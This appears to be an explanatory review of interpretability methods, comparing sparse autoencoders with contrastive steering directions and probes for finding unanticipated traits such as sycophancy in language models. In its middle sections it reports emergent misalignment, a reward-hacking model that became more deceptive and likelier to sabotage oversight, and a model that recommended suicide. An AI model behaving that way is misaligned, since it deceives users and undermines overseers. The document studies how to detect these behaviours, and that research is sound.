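# Searching sparse dictionaries for unanticipated character traits in language models

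## Sparse dictionaries, contrastive directions and what counts as an unanticipated trait

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by predicting what comes next. As it processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, and interpretability researchers try to work out what those numbers represent. One of their tools, the sparse dictionary, breaks the activations into a very large set of simpler components, many of which correspond to something a person can name, such as a bridge, a bug in a program or flattery. Researchers don't specify these components in advance. Some therefore see the dictionary as a way to discover character traits in a model, such as sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering users regardless of the truth), deceit or malice, that no one had thought to test for.

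Critics answer that simpler methods work better once researchers know which trait to look for. Others agree that open-ended discovery is useful but think it doesn't require a sparse dictionary. The evidence for settling this disagreement is a modest number of actual discoveries, and evaluating them requires some technical background.

### Activations and directions

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it keeps a vector, a list of numbers that every layer of the network reads and adds to. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. Just as a vector of three numbers is a point in ordinary space, the model's vectors are points in a space with far more dimensions, and the geometry works the same way.

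Most of the work described here assumes the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a concept corresponds to a direction in that space. The further an activation extends along the direction for legal language, for example, the more strongly the model represents legal language at that point. Single neurons, the individual numbers in the list, make poor units of analysis because one neuron usually responds to several unrelated things. The superposition hypothesis would explain this. A space with many dimensions has room for many more almost-perpendicular directions than it has dimensions, and a network can use the extra directions to represent extra concepts. Anthropic's *Towards monosemanticity* gave an early demonstration by splitting a layer of 512 neurons in a small model into more than 4,000 features. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) also start from this hypothesis in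 *Scaling Monosemanticity*, a study of the Anthropic model Claude 3 Sonnet. They find the theory useful in practice but concede that it remains lightly tested.

### How a sparse dictionary works

The usual form of sparse dictionary is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE, a small two-layer network that researchers train on the activations of the model they want to study. Its first layer, the encoder, turns an activation vector x into a value for each of n units, called features:

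fᵢ(x) = ReLU(eᵢ · x + cᵢ)

Here eᵢ is a list of learned weights, cᵢ is a learned offset, and ReLU replaces any negative result with zero. The second layer, the decoder, tries to rebuild the original vector from those values:

x̂ = b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + … + fₙ(x)dₙ

Each dᵢ is the direction in activation space that belongs to feature i, and b is a constant. Training adjusts all of these to make the following quantity small on average:

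loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x)‖dᵢ‖

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes active features, with λ setting the strength of the penalty, which trains the network to describe each activation with few of them. The penalty includes ‖dᵢ‖, the length of the feature's direction, because otherwise training could lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by shrinking every fᵢ and lengthening every dᵢ to match.

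*Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) replaced the sparsity penalty with a hard limit on the number of active features. Its TopK encoder keeps the K largest values and sets the rest to zero, so the loss is the reconstruction error alone. This also avoids a known side effect of the penalty, which shrinks every active value towards zero. The OpenAI team used this encoder to train a dictionary of 16 million features on GPT-4's activations.

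Templeton and colleagues' largest dictionary had about 34 million features, but 65% of them were never active in a sample of ten million tokens. In each of their three dictionaries, fewer than 300 features were active per token on average, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. The dictionary does not capture whatever the model represents in the unexplained variance.

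No term in either loss refers to flattery, deceit or any other trait. That is the sense in which the training is unsupervised.

### Labels and steering

Training produces features that are numbered but not named. To interpret one, researchers run a large body of text through the model and look for what the passages that activate the feature most have in common. People can't read through millions of features, so a language model usually writes the labels. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) describe the basic procedure in *Position*. The labelling model receives some texts where the feature has a high value and some where it has a low one, and states the concept common to the first group. A model then marks whether further texts contain that concept, and the researchers measure how closely the marks agree with the feature's actual values. Labels can still be wrong. Gao and colleagues recall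 a feature that responded to the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", for which the much broader label "stop" scored well.

Even an accurate label describes only the texts that activate a feature. To find out how a feature affects the model's output, researchers steer the model by adding or subtracting the feature's direction during text generation, or by clamping the feature to a fixed value. When Templeton and colleagues clamped a feature labeled "Golden Gate Bridge" to ten times its highest observed value, Claude began to identify itself as the bridge.

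A feature is also much narrower than a trait, which is a lasting tendency in how a model behaves across many prompts. A feature for deceit may be active simply because the model is reading a spy novel. Templeton and colleagues warn that knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying are different things. Steering alone doesn't show that a model has a trait either. They made Claude produce racist tirades by clamping a feature for hatred and slurs to twenty times its maximum activation, but said this did not mean the model would talk that way in normal operation.

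### Contrastive directions

The main rival method begins with the trait. A researcher names it, gathers a set P of texts that show it and a set N of texts that do not, records the activation h for each text, and subtracts one average from the other:

v = mean of h over P − mean of h over N

The result is a contrastive direction. Courtis and Hu (2026), in *Mechanistic Personality Analysis of LLMs Steering Personality via Latent Feature Interventions*, use this formula for the Big Five personality traits. For extraversion, P holds prompts telling the model it is outgoing and energetic, and N holds prompts telling it that it is reserved. Contrastive Activation Addition, a widely used version, uses multiple-choice questions. Each question yields one text ending in the answer that fits the target behaviour and another ending in the answer that does not (*Understanding Unreliability of Steering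 Vectors in Language Models*, 2026). Steering then replaces the activation h with h + αv, where a positive α strengthens the trait and a negative α weakens it.

A toy case with activations of three numbers shows the arithmetic. Suppose the first number rises with flattery, the second rises with how much the conversation concerns law, and the third is 2 when the reply picks option A and 0 when it picks option B. Two flattering replies have the activations (4, 1, 2) and (6, 3, 2), with mean (5, 2, 2). Two honest replies to the same questions have (1, 1, 0) and (1, 3, 0), with mean (1, 2, 0). So

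v = (5, 2, 2) − (1, 2, 0) = (4, 0, 2)

Adding half of v to a new activation of (2, 5, 0) gives (4, 5, 1), which contains more flattery and also leans towards option A.

That lean is an accident of the examples, since both flattering replies were option A. Real studies can have the same problem. *THESIS-MoE* (2026) points out that a sycophancy direction from forced answers may mix sycophancy with the representation of the answer, so it holds the answer fixed and compares prompts with and without the user's stated belief. *PCA-guided Activation Scaling for Monotonic Bidirectional Control over LLM Sycophancy* (2026) still contrasts different answers but ends both texts in a pair on the same answer token. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) observes that a clean separation also doesn't prove that the model uses the direction, so it checks that steering moves sycophancy both up and down.

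The zero in the middle of v matters more for discovery. A trait that nobody has in mind, such as contempt for a third party, could take the place of legal subject matter. If it were present to the same degree in both sets, the subtraction would remove it completely. A dictionary trained on many such activations could give contempt its own unit, provided that contempt varied from text to text. But a researcher using the dictionary would have no reason to look at that unit before the one for option A.

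Collecting examples now takes little work. In *Playing Devil's Advocate*, Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026) built their sycophancy direction from about 2,000 labelled pairs, but they also describe an automated pipeline by Chen and colleagues (2025) that generates the contrasting responses from a description of the trait. *AntiPaSTO* (2026) trains an honesty direction with no human judgement of any output, but its paired prompts still open with phrases such as "You are honest", so the method still depends on somebody having named the trait.

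### Where supervision comes back in

The same caution applies to dictionaries, because training one and choosing features from it are separate steps. Templeton and colleagues had too many features to inspect, so they mainly wrote prompts about a concept of interest and checked which features were active. They often kept only the features that were active on every prompt in one set and inactive on a contrasting set. To find a feature for unsafe code, they fitted a classifier to labelled examples of secure and vulnerable programs.

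Courtis and Hu make the overlap with contrastive directions explicit. They took a ready-made dictionary for a small open model, passed the two averages from the formula above through its encoder, subtracted one result from the other, and ranked the features by the size of the difference. The search was supervised even though the dictionary's training was not, so it could show that extraversion involves unexpected features but could not find a trait missing from the list of five. *Facet-Level Persona Control by Trait-Activated Routing with Contrastive SAE for Role-Playing LLMs* (2026) introduces supervision earlier, adding a contrastive term to the dictionary's training so that its features line up with chosen facets of personality.

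Researchers can select features without naming a trait in advance. Peng and colleagues describe a study of news headlines in which the researchers selected the features that best predicted reader engagement and only then read the labels. In model diffing, researchers choose two versions of a model and look for features that differ between them. One tool for this is the crosscoder, a dictionary trained on both models at once. Templeton and colleagues asked Claude about itself and discarded the features that also responded to a question about the weather. The remaining features included ones for destructive AI, entrapment and ghosts. The researchers urged caution in interpreting these features, since a model might use a feature for harmful AI merely to explain that it is harmless.

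So a finding made with a dictionary is evidence for unsupervised discovery only to the extent that the choice of which features to examine was also open.

### Judging a claimed discovery

An unanticipated trait need not be an exotic one. Peng and colleagues call a concept unknown when the researcher could not have specified beforehand that this concept answers the question at hand, however familiar it looks afterwards. Everybody knows what sarcasm is. That a particular model turns sarcastic after a particular course of training could still be news. Three questions sort the cases:

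1. Was the behaviour known, planted or unplanted?
2. Did steering, or the model's ordinary behaviour, confirm the find?
3. Would a supervised direction or ordinary prompting have found it anyway?

Known behaviour is behaviour that somebody had observed before the search began. A dictionary may still explain it. In emergent misalignment, for instance, a model becomes broadly malicious after training on narrow bad examples such as insecure code, and a researcher who has already seen the malice can be surprised by the mechanism behind it. Discovering that mechanism only indirectly supports the claim that dictionaries reveal unsuspected traits. Planted behaviour is behaviour that one team deliberately trains into a model and hides from the people searching for it. The search can be scored fairly because the correct answer is known, but that answer is always something the first team was able to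 think of. Unplanted behaviour, which nobody had deliberately trained in or reported, is what advocates of dictionaries most need to find, but it is the hardest to verify because there is no known answer to check against.

Confirmation is therefore important, and steering is weaker confirmation than it looks. Kelkar and colleagues steered two models and used random directions of the same strength as a control. On Gemma 2 27B, the random directions barely changed sycophancy. On Qwen 3 32B, they reduced it noticeably on average, and the effects of the directions under study were only 1.0 to 1.7 standard deviations beyond the random mean. Part of the effect on Qwen may therefore come from steering in any direction. Behaviour on new prompts with unmodified activations is better evidence for a trait, because "trait" refers to behaviour.

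Hindsight makes it hard to judge whether another method would have found a trait. Once a dictionary has pointed to contempt, anyone can write contemptuous and respectful examples and subtract their activations to get a direction for it. The fair comparison is with the directions and prompts that a competent team would have tried before the find. Some of these may affect traits they weren't designed for. Kelkar and colleagues took existing directions for the roles of Skeptic, Devil's Advocate and Judge, which other researchers had extracted without any sycophancy data. On average, these achieved 68% (Gemma) and 98% (Qwen) of the reduction in sycophancy that a purpose-built direction gave, although they were almost unrelated to it geometrically. But the team already knew it was looking for sycophancy, and used sycophancy questions to set the steering strength and measure the result. The experiment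 therefore doesn't show that the role directions would have alerted anyone to the trait.

The comparison also depends on how good the contrastive direction is. Templeton and colleagues took seven features that steered Claude successfully and built a contrastive direction for each from one or two examples on each side. In five of the seven cases, only the feature steered usefully. They did not claim that features steer better in general, because contrastive directions built from more examples might do as well or better. They expected features to be valuable mainly for abstractions that nobody had thought to specify in advance.

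## The case for dictionaries: they can surface traits nobody has named

Peng and colleagues have turned this expectation into a general argument about what dictionaries are for. They distinguish tasks where the concept is an input from tasks where it is an output. Researchers supply the concept when they ask whether a text mentions dogs, steer a model to be less sycophantic, or try to erase its knowledge of biosecurity. In other tasks they start with only a question, such as what the most-clicked headlines have in common, and the concept is what they hope to find.

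Peng and colleagues use this distinction to explain a mixed record. Dictionaries performed worse than simple baselines in two large benchmarks, and Google DeepMind's interpretability team responded by giving them lower priority. But both benchmarks used concepts that the researchers had chosen beforehand, with one testing only detection and the other testing detection and steering. Dictionaries are at a disadvantage on such tasks because their reconstruction of an activation loses some of the information in the original. The methods that outperformed them are poorly suited to listing concepts that nobody has specified.

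Countless concepts could separate popular headlines from unpopular ones, and nobody can test them all. A dictionary narrows them to a finite list that researchers can search, and its features are often precise enough to answer a question. Peng and colleagues take an example from Lindsey and colleagues (2025), who examined a model's features as it wrote a rhyming couplet. The first line ended in "grab it", and a feature for "rabbit" was active before the model began the second. Because the feature was specific to rabbits rather than animals in general, it suggested that the model had planned its rhyme, and further interventions confirmed this.

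Errors also do less damage in discovery than in detection. Once researchers have put a concept into words, they can check the texts for it directly and ignore the activations. A feature that misses half the relevant texts is a bad detector, but it can still lead to a correct hypothesis. Checking exposes false leads, but it can't recover missed concepts, because a concept with no feature of its own never becomes a hypothesis.

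Peng and colleagues first made this argument in June 2025 and revised it for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference. The current version has a new title and takes a softer position on known concepts. They now cite work in which dictionaries compete well on tasks involving known concepts, especially when cost matters, and they don't rule out further progress on those tasks. They also added practical examples of discovery and a section on opposing views. One is that the most important problems involve known concepts, so an advantage in discovery is worth little. Peng and colleagues reply with a list of open research questions from several fields, including what undesirable behaviours language models exhibit.

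### Hypothesis generation

Their main example is the headline study, by the same five researchers. *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, Peng and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called HypotheSAEs. It needs a collection of texts and an outcome y for each text, such as how often people clicked on it.

First, an embedding model turns each text into a single vector, and the researchers train a sparse autoencoder on those vectors. About a thousand features are enough, because the dictionary only has to describe one type of text. The result is a table Z with a row for each text and a column for each feature.

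Next, the researchers predict the outcome from the features using the LASSO, a regression that penalizes large coefficients. It chooses the coefficients β that minimize

error in predicting y from Zβ + λ Σⱼ |βⱼ|

The penalty sets many coefficients to exactly zero. The researchers adjust λ until the number of nonzero coefficients equals the number of hypotheses they want, which was 20 in the main tests.

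GPT-4o then labels each selected feature in the usual way, using ten texts where the feature has high activity and ten where it has low activity. It proposes three labels, a cheaper model checks each against 200 texts, and the researchers keep the best one.

Validation uses texts held out from all these steps. The cheaper model marks which of the 20 concepts are present in each text, and the researchers regress the outcome on all the marks together. A hypothesis succeeds if its coefficient differs from zero at p < 0.0025, which is 0.05 divided by 20. This stage tests the concepts as worded in English, without using the dictionary.

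Movva and colleagues tested the method on three real datasets. Headlines contains pairs of headlines for the same article on the website Upworthy, which showed readers one or the other at random. Congress contains speeches from 2005 to 2007 with the speaker's party, and Yelp contains restaurant reviews with star ratings. The researchers compared the method with three others. BERTopic clusters the embeddings and names each cluster. NLParam trains a small neural network to predict the outcome and has a language model name its hidden units. HypoGeniC shows labelled examples to a language model and asks it for hypotheses.

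| Method | Headlines (of 20) | Yelp (of 20) | Congress (of 20) | Total (of 60) | Cost on Congress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HypotheSAEs | 15 | 15 | 15 | 45 | $1.29 |
| NLParam | 5 | 11 | 8 | 24 | $69.92 |
| BERTopic | 1 | 12 | 10 | 23 | $0.19 |
| HypoGeniC | 3 | 12 | 5 | 20 | $11.02 |

The first four columns of numbers count the hypotheses that succeeded. To save money, the researchers gave NLParam and HypoGeniC no more than 20,000 texts, while HypotheSAEs had 114,000 speeches and 200,000 reviews. This difference in data can't explain the result on Headlines, where every method had the full training set of 8,800 and the dictionary's lead was largest.

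The dictionary's lead in predictive accuracy is much smaller. On Congress, its 20 hypotheses together reached an AUC of 0.70, against 0.68 for HypoGeniC. (AUC is the chance of ranking a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing scores 0.5.) On Yelp, HypoGeniC predicted slightly better, but its strongest hypotheses included "expresses disappointment with the overall dining experience", which nearly restates the star rating. The dictionary produced hypotheses about food poisoning, rude staff and dishonest business practices, which are more useful to someone looking for things to investigate.

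An ablation gives the cleanest evidence for the dictionary itself. Movva and colleagues removed it, kept the rest of the procedure, and chose 20 units from the raw embeddings, their principal components, or a small network trained to predict the outcome. The best alternative produced 30 significant hypotheses out of 60, against 45 with the dictionary. The dictionary's labels also fitted better, averaging 0.84 on F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalizes both false alarms and misses, against 0.64 for the best alternative. Three researchers in computational science also rated the hypotheses for Headlines and Congress. They found 24 of the dictionary's 30 significant hypotheses helpful and 29 interpretable. Twenty-three were significant, helpful and interpretable, compared with 7 for BERTopic, the runner-up.

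HypotheSAEs had a less consistent advantage over BERTopic when the right answers were known. Movva and colleagues took Wikipedia articles and Congressional bills that people had sorted by topic, marked a few topics as positive, and checked whether each method could recover them. On five Wikipedia topics, HypotheSAEs scored an F1 of 0.58 and BERTopic scored 0.48. On the bills, HypotheSAEs scored 0.67 and BERTopic scored 0.65, but BERTopic's wording was closer to the true topics.

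Most of the significant dictionary hypotheses added predictive power beyond earlier findings. For Congress, the researchers controlled for 300 phrases that an earlier study had listed as typical of one party or the other, and 28 of the 33 significant hypotheses still predicted party. For Headlines, they controlled for five hypotheses from an earlier study that had used a language model to look for new marketing insights, and all 15 of their own remained significant. This is a good version of the fair comparison described above, because it tests the hypotheses against ideas that competent people had already had. Still, other methods reached some of the same ideas. A favourite example of a dictionary discovery is that headlines mentioning surprise or shock get more clicks, but NLParam also produced a significant hypothesis about surprise. The study shows that a dictionary yields more distinct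 leads, but not that any particular lead could only have been found with one.

Other researchers have taken up the approach. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) places sparse autoencoders within a growing literature on hypothesis generation in economics and computer science. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) modifies the selection step to account for background variables that researchers choose, which could in principle let them set aside explanations they already have.

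### An early-warning system for misalignment

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), from OpenAI, is the best-known endorsement of dictionaries by a team studying a model's character. The team used a dictionary and model diffing to explain why GPT-4o turned malicious after training on narrow bad examples. The feature that controlled this behaviour most strongly is the "toxic persona latent". They call the work "a positive update" on unsupervised methods. They say the dictionary immediately gave them hypotheses to test by steering, and that they made progress faster than with simpler ways of finding directions in activation space. They did not time the comparison, but they were judging from experience with both approaches.

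They also propose an "early warning system" for unexpected misalignment. Developers would compare feature activity before and after a stretch of training, examine the features whose activity rose most, and use them to raise an alarm or decide where to test the model's behaviour. Developers could supplement this comparison with probes, which are classifiers trained on activations.

An experiment by Wang and colleagues suggests how early such a warning might come. They trained models on mixtures of good and bad examples, and misaligned behaviour appeared in their evaluation once bad examples made up 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code. The toxic persona feature was already clearly more active at 5%, when the evaluation score was still zero. However, the team knew to watch that feature only because they had already found it by studying visibly malicious models, so the concept was by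 then what Peng and colleagues would call an input.

A feature used to detect one problem can also help detect a related one. The same feature became more active in a model that had learned reward hacking, here meaning cheating on programming tasks to earn a high score in training. That model scored zero on the main misalignment evaluation, but in other tests it was more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight.

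A second experiment comes closer to open discovery. Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison without their misalignment prompts, using only the texts they had trained the models on. The toxic persona feature and three features for sarcasm ranked among the top 100, out of 2.1 million. Someone could read a hundred labels in an afternoon, so a person who didn't suspect malice might have noticed these. But in the next step of the original search, the researchers steered each candidate and measured its effect on misalignment, which requires a test for it. Wang and colleagues say they don't know how an unsupervised version of that step would perform.

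They also describe their own case as relatively easy, because they had already seen the behaviour, another model could grade it, and it appeared without extensive sampling. The fine-tuning was brief and narrow, so a malicious persona was likely to be among the most prominent changes. The full training that follows initial text prediction changes much more, and might need a crosscoder instead of a standard dictionary. The early-warning system is therefore still a proposal, with some encouraging evidence.

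### From concepts to character

The argument also applies to character, because any list of traits covers only what its author imagined. Adding traits helps, but somebody has to think of each one. This limits behavioural tests as much as contrastive directions. Emergent misalignment shows how a list can fail. A developer who trains a model on insecure code has an obvious reason to check whether it writes insecure code elsewhere, and much less reason to ask what it would do as ruler of the world. As Wang and colleagues observe, the words that describe the training differ from those that describe its effect.

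An internal version of GPT-4o, trained without safety data so that it would answer every request, sometimes recommended suicide to users who had not raised it, a trait nobody had anticipated. This is evidence that unlisted traits arise, but weaker evidence for using dictionaries to find them, because the behaviour contributed to the model's score on an ordinary set of test prompts.

A dictionary can reveal such a trait only if the trait corresponds to one or a few features and something draws the researchers' attention to them. In the headline study, researchers used click rates to narrow a thousand features to 20. Researchers studying character usually have no such data. They can instead compare a model before and after training, as OpenAI did, but this reveals only what changed. If both versions flatter users equally, the comparison removes flattery, just as subtracting two averages removes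 whatever the two sets of examples share.

### Headlines are not character

The most obvious objection is that the strongest results concern collections of text. Movva and colleagues trained their dictionaries on embeddings of headlines, speeches and reviews that people had written, and the embedding model's own character didn't matter. Lindsey and colleagues examined the internal workings of a language model, but they studied how it rhymes and adds. Neither result shows that a dictionary can reveal a lasting tendency in how a model treats its users.

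Advocates reply that a model's responses are text too, so researchers can collect responses from two models and run the same procedure with "which model wrote this?" as the outcome. Peng and colleagues cite several such studies. In one, Tjuatja and Neubig found that the larger of two OLMo 2 models was better at using archaic spellings in historical texts. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, compared recent models and obtained hypotheses about habits such as asking the user for more context. *Towards data-centric interpretability with sparse autoencoders* defends this use of dictionaries because unsupervised training supplies many hypotheses, but acknowledges conflicting evidence about their usefulness for other purposes.

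Another example comes from the human judgements about which of two responses is better, which developers often use to shape a model's character. Movva and others applied a dictionary to the responses in such data and looked for features that predicted the judgements. They found that raters often preferred toxic responses and often rejected responses that emphasized environmental sustainability. A developer might well not have thought to check for either preference. The finding is about the raters, though, and doesn't show whether a model trained on their judgements picks up the same preferences.

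The reply largely meets the objection, because a habit that recurs across thousands of responses is a trait by the definition used here. But a search through responses can only find traits that appear in the sample. If a model turns malicious in one conversation out of a hundred thousand, a few thousand responses will probably contain no sign of it. In the models that OpenAI trained on 5% bad examples, for example, the toxic persona feature was already more active even though their responses to the evaluation prompts showed no warning signs.

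## The case for supervised directions: simpler methods do better once a trait is named

Once OpenAI had identified the toxic persona feature, it knew what to monitor. Much AI safety work also starts with a known target. A developer who already worries about sycophancy can supply examples of it and wants to measure it accurately and reduce it. Supporters of supervised methods argue that a dictionary is the wrong tool for this, and that a long enough list of named traits would leave little else for a dictionary to find. Large experiments support the first claim, but there is much less evidence for the second.

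### Detecting a named concept

The standard supervised tool for detection is the linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation. Its weights form a direction, much as a contrastive average does. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared probes on raw activations with probes on dictionary features across 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a named athlete plays basketball or whether a headline ran on the front page. The main model was Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, and the dictionaries came from Gemma Scope, a public collection by Google DeepMind.

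To build a dictionary probe, the researchers compared each feature's average activity on positive and negative examples, kept the 16 or 128 features with the largest differences, and fitted a logistic regression to them. They compared these probes with five standard methods on raw activations, including logistic regression and a small neural network. For each task, they picked the best method on validation data and scored only that one on the test data, first without dictionary probes among the candidates and then with them. This mimics having to choose a method before seeing the final result. With plenty of balanced data, the procedure picked a dictionary probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and including dictionary probes slightly lowered average performance.

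Kantamneni and colleagues expected dictionaries to do better under harder conditions, because a few meaningful features should leave less room for fitting noise. They cut the training set to as few as two examples, varied the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%, and flipped up to half of the labels. The dictionary probes gave no meaningful average improvement at any setting. They also often did worse than logistic regression on eight tasks where the test texts were of a different kind from the training texts. In one of these, a feature for "living room" scored an AUC of 0.99 in English but 0.64 after translation into French, and it was not active on the French phrase.

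Anthropic had earlier reported a slight advantage for dictionary probes that used each feature's highest value anywhere in a prompt. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same, the share of datasets on which dictionaries won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. It fell to 8.7% when they gave the raw-activation probes a better way of combining information across tokens. A companion post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, describes this as part of a pattern in which promising results disappeared once the researchers looked hard for a strong baseline, although they had wanted dictionaries to win.

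Two of their side experiments come close to discovery because they revealed flaws in datasets that nobody had been looking for. In a standard collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical, one feature's predictions repeatedly conflicted with the labels, and the sentences where this happened often turned out to be ungrammatical. Three language models voting together judged 25% of a sample to be mislabelled. In a collection of human and ChatGPT texts, a punctuation feature separated the two groups because the ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop. Logistic regression could also expose both flaws, once the researchers read the sentences where its predictions conflicted with the labels or the tokens on which it was most active.

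This counts against dictionaries, but less strongly because the researchers had the benefit of hindsight. In both cases, they used the dictionary first and then asked whether a baseline could have led them to the same finding. They also concede that a classifier yields only the single most relevant direction, while a dictionary can separate several independent ones.

### Detection and steering in AxBench

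*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested steering as well as detection, on 500 concepts and two sizes of Gemma 2. The concepts came from the labels of Gemma Scope features, so each had a feature that supposedly represented it. A language model wrote texts with and without each concept, which the supervised methods used as examples.

For steering, another language model gave each response three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the user's instruction and reading fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a response rated 0 on any of them scores 0 overall. The scores below are averages over two layers in each of the two models.

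| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Contrastive direction | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Dictionary feature, chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Dictionary feature, chosen with examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

LoRA fine-tunes a model by training only a small set of added weights. ReFT-r1, Wu and colleagues' own method, trains a single direction for both detection and steering.

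In the detection results, a dictionary feature chosen by its published label scored 0.695. When the researchers instead used labelled examples to choose the feature that best separated the texts, the score rose to 0.917, only 0.025 below the contrastive direction. Most of the dictionary's deficit therefore came from matching concepts to features, which is still a problem for anyone who relies on labels to search a dictionary. The task was also fairly easy, since a classifier that only counted words reached 0.914.

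In *AxBench*'s steering tests, contrastive directions beat dictionary features, 0.239 to 0.165, but both scores are poor. Prompting and fine-tuning did much better. The results therefore support using contrastive directions to measure a named concept, and prompting or fine-tuning to make a model express it.

### Why Google DeepMind changed course

In a 2025 progress report, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team described their own test on a problem closer to safety: detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts disguised with jailbreaks (wordings designed to get past a model's refusals). The difficult part was generalization. They trained probes on about 4,000 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other sources, with jailbreaks the probes had not seen. They also included harmless prompts that looked harmful, such as a request to put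 a dangerous question into capital letters.

An ordinary linear probe had an AUC of 1.0 on the familiar data and above 0.999 on the new data. The best single dictionary feature could not fit the training set. Probes on about 20 features could, but they did clearly worse on the new prompts, where the team had expected dictionaries to have an advantage. Training the dictionaries further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

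Smith and colleagues fitted a linear probe to the dictionary's reconstruction of each activation, so the probe was not restricted to a few features. Its AUC was lower than that of a probe on the original activations by about 0.002 on familiar test data and 0.048 on the new data. The dictionary had discarded information that mattered little on familiar prompts but more on new ones. The team could not say whether a better dictionary would fix this, or whether harmful intent is a mixture of many concepts that no small set of features would capture. Of these results, the closest to a character trait is one they cite from Apollo Research, an organization that studies deceptive AI, in which linear probes beat dictionary probes at detecting deceptive behaviour.

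Smith and colleagues gave dictionary research lower priority, but they did not consider their own experiment sufficient reason to do so. They also acted because *AxBench*, the 113-task study and a study of unlearning had similar findings, and because so much earlier work had produced few clear wins over baselines. These sources are not fully independent, since Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, are also among the 113-task study's five authors. *AxBench* comes from a different group.

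The team conceded that unsupervised methods make unanticipated features easier to find. While checking which features separated harmful from harmless prompts, they noticed a feature for question marks. Only the harmless set contained questions, so a probe could have scored well by detecting question marks. They doubted they would have caught this using only linear probes, unless they had read the data by hand. They removed this and other accidental differences before running the comparison, which probably helped the linear probes too. They were "particularly excited" about using dictionaries to debug mysterious failures, but from the dictionary they had so far learned as much about datasets as about models.

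By the end of 2025, the team had turned its preference for simple tools into a general policy. Its strategy post, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, recommends starting with methods such as prompting, steering and probing, and adding complexity only after they fail. It allows exploratory work if researchers limit their time on it and check the results on a measurable task. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) supports the policy with Anthropic's work on whether Claude recognizes that it is being evaluated, where simple steering worked better than complex methods. In an interview that year with 80,000 Hours, a careers organization, he called himself "a big convert to probes".

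### How far newer work narrows the gap

The most direct reply to *AxBench* is *Steering LLMs?*, from May 2026. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) suspected that poor labels had made dictionaries perform worse. They took posts from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites where users tag their posts by topic, and searched for features whose activity matched a tag such as "baseball". They filtered out features that seemed unlikely to affect the model's output and kept the 50 best matches for each site. On several sites, steering Gemma 2 9B with these features scored about as well as the LoRA result in *AxBench*, though prompting remained better.

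The new scores come from a different test. Wu and colleagues fixed 500 concepts and tested each method on all of them, while Jørgensen and Hansen kept the concepts that the dictionary matched best. They also tuned the steering strength for each feature separately and used simpler tags than the original labels, which raised the score for prompting as well. On the more informative rating, whether the concept appeared in the response, features scored nearly as well as prompting, so most of the remaining gap must lie in fluency and in following the instruction. Jørgensen and Hansen call feature steering "controlled damage" to the model.

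This narrows the gap in steering by adding supervision, since somebody had to tag the posts. Progress on detection is harder to see. When Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight dictionary designs published between 2023 and 2024, the newer ones did slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) created artificial data from features they had chosen, and the dictionaries recovered only 9% of those features. Real activations may differ from this artificial data, but if dictionaries miss features there too, that would limit discovery as well as detection.

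### If the list is long enough

All of these results concern concepts that someone had supplied, so they leave untested the open-ended discovery for which Peng and colleagues recommend dictionaries.

Supporters of supervised directions can answer that open search matters less as it gets easier to turn a named trait into a direction. A language model can write the contrasting examples from a description, as in the pipeline by Chen and colleagues. Wu and colleagues built dictionaries of supervised directions covering 16,000 concepts, and put the cost at about $0.008 per concept, or roughly $130 for the whole set. They also trained a model to produce a direction directly from a written description.

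Using such a list also takes little compute, because measuring an activation along a direction requires one dot product, the same operation that a sparse autoencoder's encoder performs for each feature. A developer could therefore measure thousands of named traits before and after a training run and inspect those that changed most, as OpenAI proposed doing with features. The names would also be more dependable in one respect. While a feature's label is a guess made after training, a trait's description determines the examples used to compute its contrastive direction, though accidental patterns in those examples can still distort the result.

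A trait missing from the list might still show up along the direction for a related trait. For example, the directions for Skeptic and Judge reduced sycophancy, although nobody had built them for that purpose.

The 16,000 concepts, however, came from the labels of dictionary features, as did the 500 in the benchmark. The longest list in the literature on this argument therefore depended on the unsupervised method that supervised directions were meant to replace. A developer could instead ask a language model for a list of traits. That list would probably cover traits with common names well, including flattery, spite, evasiveness and vanity. It would be less likely to include a tendency that has no common name or appears only in particular circumstances, such as giving worse advice to users who mention a rival company.

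Adding circumstances makes the list grow quickly. A thousand traits in a thousand circumstances make a million descriptions, which would cost about $8,000 at Wu and colleagues' rate. A large laboratory could easily afford that, but it would then have to decide which results to believe. If only 1% of the directions moved for irrelevant reasons, it would have 10,000 false leads to check. Dictionaries with millions of features have the same problem, so this objection applies to both methods.

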